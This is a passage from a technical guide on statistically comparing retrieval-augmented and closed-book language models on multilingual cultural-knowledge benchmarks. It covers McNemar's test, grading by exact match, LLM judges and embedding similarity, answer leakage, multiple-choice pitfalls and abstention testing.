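Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't help to show which version is better. The evidence is in the questions that changed. If retrieval made no real difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. With n changed answers, of which the larger group (gains or losses) has m, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

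p = 2 × [C(n, m) + C(n, m + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. If the split is exactly even, p is 1. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. A small p means that chance alone would rarely produce such a split.

#### Two changed answers out of 18

The 11-point fall in the Spanish multiple-choice score that Bogdanova and colleagues saw with the local database may amount to two questions out of 18. Suppose that two right answers became wrong and nothing else changed. Then n and m are both 2, and

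p = 2 × 1/4 = 0.5.

If three answers were lost and one gained, the net change would be the same but p would rise to 0.63. An 11-point fall on 18 questions is therefore almost no evidence that the database does harm, though it doesn't show that the database is harmless either. For p to fall below the customary 0.05, at least six answers, a third of the test, would have to change, even if they all changed in the same direction.

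#### Sixty gained and 30 lost out of 500

Now suppose that a model gets 300 of 500 questions right closed-book and 330 right with retrieval:

| | Right with retrieval | Not right with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | 270 | 30 |
| **Not right closed-book** | 60 | 140 |

Ninety answers changed, and 60 of those changes were gains. The exact test gives p = 0.002, so chance alone would produce such a split only about once in 500 tests. With this many changes, a simpler version of McNemar's test is accurate enough:

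χ² = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10,

which corresponds to p = 0.0016. The gain is 6 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the true improvement is probably between 2 and 10 points.

Keeping the results for each question makes the test much more sensitive. An analyst with only the two totals, 300 and 330, would have to treat them as scores on unrelated sets of questions, which would give a p of about 0.05.

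The same rates in one country with 100 questions would give 12 gains and 6 losses. The improvement is again 6 points, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.24). With 30 countries and a cutoff of 0.05, however, one or two may pass by luck alone, so a surprising result for one country needs a second test on new questions.

The test also assumes that the changes are independent. If one bad passage turns five correct answers about Mexican food into wrong ones, those five losses are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Benchmarks that ask the same question several times with different options have the same problem.

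#### When declined answers change

"Not right" covers both errors and abstentions, and counting them separately can change whether retrieval appears to help. Suppose the 200 questions the model missed closed-book were 120 errors and 80 abstentions, while all 170 misses with retrieval were errors. Retrieval then added 30 right answers and 50 errors. If each right answer earns one point and each error loses one, the score fell from 180 to 160, despite the small p-value for the increase in right answers.

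The builder should therefore run the test a second time, comparing "wrong" with "not wrong". To test the penalised score itself, a program can calculate how much each question's score changed, flip the signs of those changes at random several thousand times, and count how often the new total is at least as far from zero as the original.

### How grading misleads

All these calculations depend on marking the answers correctly, which is difficult, as SemEval-2026 Task 7 shows. Ousidhoum and colleagues scored short answers by exact matching after cleaning up the text for each language. For instance, they reduced Arabic words to their basic forms and removed accents from French, Spanish and Greek. Annotators had also listed synonyms and alternative spellings, but kept broad and narrow answers separate, so "fruit" does not match "mango".

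Exact matching scores NO_ANSWER as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so abstaining can never raise a system's score. It also marks some correct answers as wrong. Team GUIR, from Georgetown University, asked people to grade its Persian answers, and their ratings were 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer's. That difference is far larger than the 5 points that separated GUIR from the winning team on the new short-answer questions.

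Such errors can lower some versions' scores more than others, because retrieval can change the wording of an answer as well as its content. Persian has a formal and an informal word for bread, *nān* and *nūn*. A model might use the formal word when answering closed-book and copy the informal one from a local forum when using retrieval. If the reference list has only the formal word, the scorer will give the second answer a lower score even though it is just as good.

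#### Similarity scores and the croissant

Ousidhoum and colleagues chose not to accept answers based on how similar their embedding vectors are to those of reference answers, because an answer can be close in meaning and still be wrong. In their example, having a croissant for breakfast is similar in meaning to having cake or bread, but only one of these may be right when the question is about a country's habits. Wrong answers about culture are often like this, because a model that doesn't know the local food tends to name another food. Clock times raise the same problem, since "dinner at 19:00" and "dinner at 21:00" are nearly the same text.

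Three members of GUIR favour similarity scoring for Persian. With others at Georgetown, Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *TARAZ*, graded the same answers to BLEnD's Persian questions in several ways. The similarity scorer accepted an answer when its cosine similarity to a reference answer was above 0.85:

| Model | Exact matching | GPT-5 as grader | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 79.4% | 81.6% | 84.9% |
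| GPT-5 | 73.2% | 71.9% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 47.4% | 57.0% | 63.2% |
| Dorna (8 billion) | 49.1% | 47.8% | 54.8% |

The grading method can change both the ranking of models and the gaps between them. Dorna, a small model adapted to Persian, is slightly ahead of the far larger Llama under exact matching but 9 points behind when GPT-5 does the grading. Claude leads GPT-5 by 6 points under exact matching but only barely under similarity.

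To see which grader was best, three people marked 70 of GPT-5's answers. The similarity scorer agreed with the majority of them 95.1% of the time, and GPT-5 as a grader did so 82.4% of the time. But the people had marked more than 85% of the answers right, so a program that accepted everything would also have done well. The sample has so few wrong answers that it hardly tests the organisers' worry about croissants. The percentages also fit totals of 61 answers for the similarity scorer and 68 for GPT-5, so the two may not have graded quite the same answers. The human graders agreed with one another only 80% to 86% of the time.

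#### Language models as graders

A language model can grade answers using instructions that a similarity score cannot follow, such as accepting another spelling of a dish but rejecting a different dish. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro this way for MSQA. The grader checks whether each response contains the meaning of the reference answer, allowing for aliases and transliterations. A second pass sorts the remaining responses into wrong answers and those that give no definite answer, which exact matching cannot do.

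People checked 600 of Gemini's grading decisions in nine languages and agreed with 98% of them. They agreed just as often when Gemini graded answers from Gemini as when it graded those from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so there was no sign that it favoured its own answers. However, the check didn't cover English or Chinese. It also tested only Gemini's judgement of whether an answer was right, not whether it could tell wrong answers from abstentions, which matters most to a builder who penalises errors. All 600 responses came from large models, and a small model's output may be harder to interpret.

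Grading was less reliable on the Persian BLEnD questions, where GPT-5 wrongly rejected nine answers and wrongly accepted three. Iranmanesh and colleagues cite research showing that language-model graders mark down answers that express uncertainty, even when those answers are right. Such a grader would penalise the caution that the builder is trying to encourage.

Combining methods avoids most of these problems with little extra work. Code should first count the NO_ANSWER outputs, so that no grader has to interpret them, and mark exact matches as correct. A language model can then grade the remaining answers without knowing which version produced each one. Finally, residents should check only the questions on which the versions received different marks, which is 90 questions in the 500-question example.

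### Questions the model may have seen before

Ousidhoum and colleagues suspected that Gemini and GPT-5 had been trained on the older, public BLEnD questions, because scores on them were nearly perfect. In Amharic, for example, king001 got 97.8% of the short answers right, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4.1.

king001's scores contain another clue. It got exactly the same score about Ethiopia in Amharic and in English, and the same is true for Algeria, Azerbaijan, Greece and Iran, among others. A system that works out its answers normally does better in one language than the other, as GPT-4.1 did with 35.4% in Amharic and 42.2% in English. Identical scores are what one would expect if the reference answers were available to the system, either from the model's training or from its knowledge base. The published results don't show which.

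The pattern is weaker in the multiple-choice results. GUIR's system, which used GPT-5-mini and a debate between several copies of a model, scored 98.5% on the old questions and 94.8% on the new ones. GPT-4.1 scored 87.9% and 92.7%, so the old questions were not easier in general. GUIR made 88% fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on the old questions but only 29% fewer on the new ones. The two sets cover different countries, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a builder who had seen only the old results would have greatly overestimated how much the debate method would help on the new questions.

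The safest protection against leaked answers is to test the system on new, unpublished questions. If a change helps greatly on public questions but hardly at all on unpublished ones, the builder should suspect a leak.

### What multiple choice hides

The top scores on the new data were 94.8% on multiple-choice questions and 59.5% on short-answer questions. These averages cover different sets of countries and languages, but the gap is almost the same for GPT-4.1 alone.

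Blind guessing explains only part of the gap. A model that could answer 59.5% of the questions and guessed the rest from four options would score about 70%. Most of the remaining 25 points probably come from seeing the options, which lets a model identify a correct answer it could not have produced or rule out the wrong ones.

The multiple-choice options also make differences between countries look smaller. GPT-4.1 scored 29 points lower on questions about Morocco than on those about Australia in English short answers, but only 5 points lower in multiple choice. A builder who tested only with multiple choice might conclude that the model hardly needed Moroccan sources.

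A multiple-choice test usually gives the system no way to decline, because the scorer accepts only a letter from A to D. A builder can add a fifth option, "none of these, or not known", and remove the right answer from some of the questions. The program should also shuffle the options, since team uir-cis-7 found that their order affected the results. Short-answer questions are still a better test if the finished system will answer in its own words.

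### Deciding what counts as right

BLEnD accepts any short answer that one of the five residents gave. This rule is generous, but it can still be too strict, because five people can't list everything that is normal in a country. If 20% of residents would name a certain snack, five randomly chosen residents will all leave it out about a third of the time.

The builder can deal with both problems by collecting the answers from every version of the system, removing any sign of which version produced them, and asking several more residents whether people in their country would accept each one. Accepted answers go on the reference list, and the program grades all versions again. A second score that counts only answers with at least two votes is also worth reporting. If retrieval raises the first score but not the second, it may be finding unusual local habits instead of common ones.

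Residents' "I don't know" answers need separate treatment. Ousidhoum and colleagues let annotators choose between "I don't know" and "does not apply to my culture"; their example is a Bulgarian asked about the Mid-Autumn Festival. If most residents say that a question doesn't apply, the system should decline or point out the mistake. If two don't know but three give the same answer, the system should try to find that answer. If nobody knows, the question isn't about everyday knowledge, although a reliable document might still answer it.

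Researchers often discard questions that seem unanswerable. Iranmanesh and colleagues dropped those that at least five annotators couldn't answer or at least three considered inapplicable. This makes sense for measuring knowledge, but it removes many of the questions on which a system should abstain.

A test of abstention needs those questions back, along with some made for the purpose:

- **Customs that don't exist in the country.** "What do people in Bulgaria eat at the Mid-Autumn Festival?" qualifies once Bulgarian residents have confirmed that it doesn't apply.
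- **Missing details.** "What do people there eat at New Year?" has no answer until the user names a country.
- **Missing evidence.** The builder takes a question that the model gets wrong closed-book, deletes every passage with the answer from the knowledge base and blocks the web pages that contain it.

Each unanswerable question should have a matching answerable one, such as the same festival question about China. Otherwise a system could score well by declining every question about festivals. The two groups also need separate results. A system that declines 90% of the unanswerable questions and 10% of the answerable ones can tell them apart, while one that declines 60% of both is declining often without distinguishing between them.

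### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage rises and precision falls | The new source turns abstentions into guesses | Answers to questions the system used to decline |
| Losses in one country only | A misleading passage, a wrong country tag, or a model that already knew the answers | The passages behind each lost answer |
| Retrieval recall rises but right answers don't | Distractors, or a model that misreads the text | The same questions with only the answer passage in the prompt |
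| Each source works alone but the cascade does worse | An early stage accepts too many answers | Questions that a later stage would have got right |
| A score near zero in one language | Wrong output language, format or file encoding | Twenty raw outputs |
| Multiple choice improves but short answers don't | The options do much of the work | Short answers to the same questions |
| Excellent scores on public questions only | Leaked answers | Copies of the questions in the sources |
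| The automatic score falls but residents notice no change | Different wording | Lost answers, graded by hand |
| Two identical runs give different scores | Random sampling or changed search results | The same run with saved results and fixed model settings |
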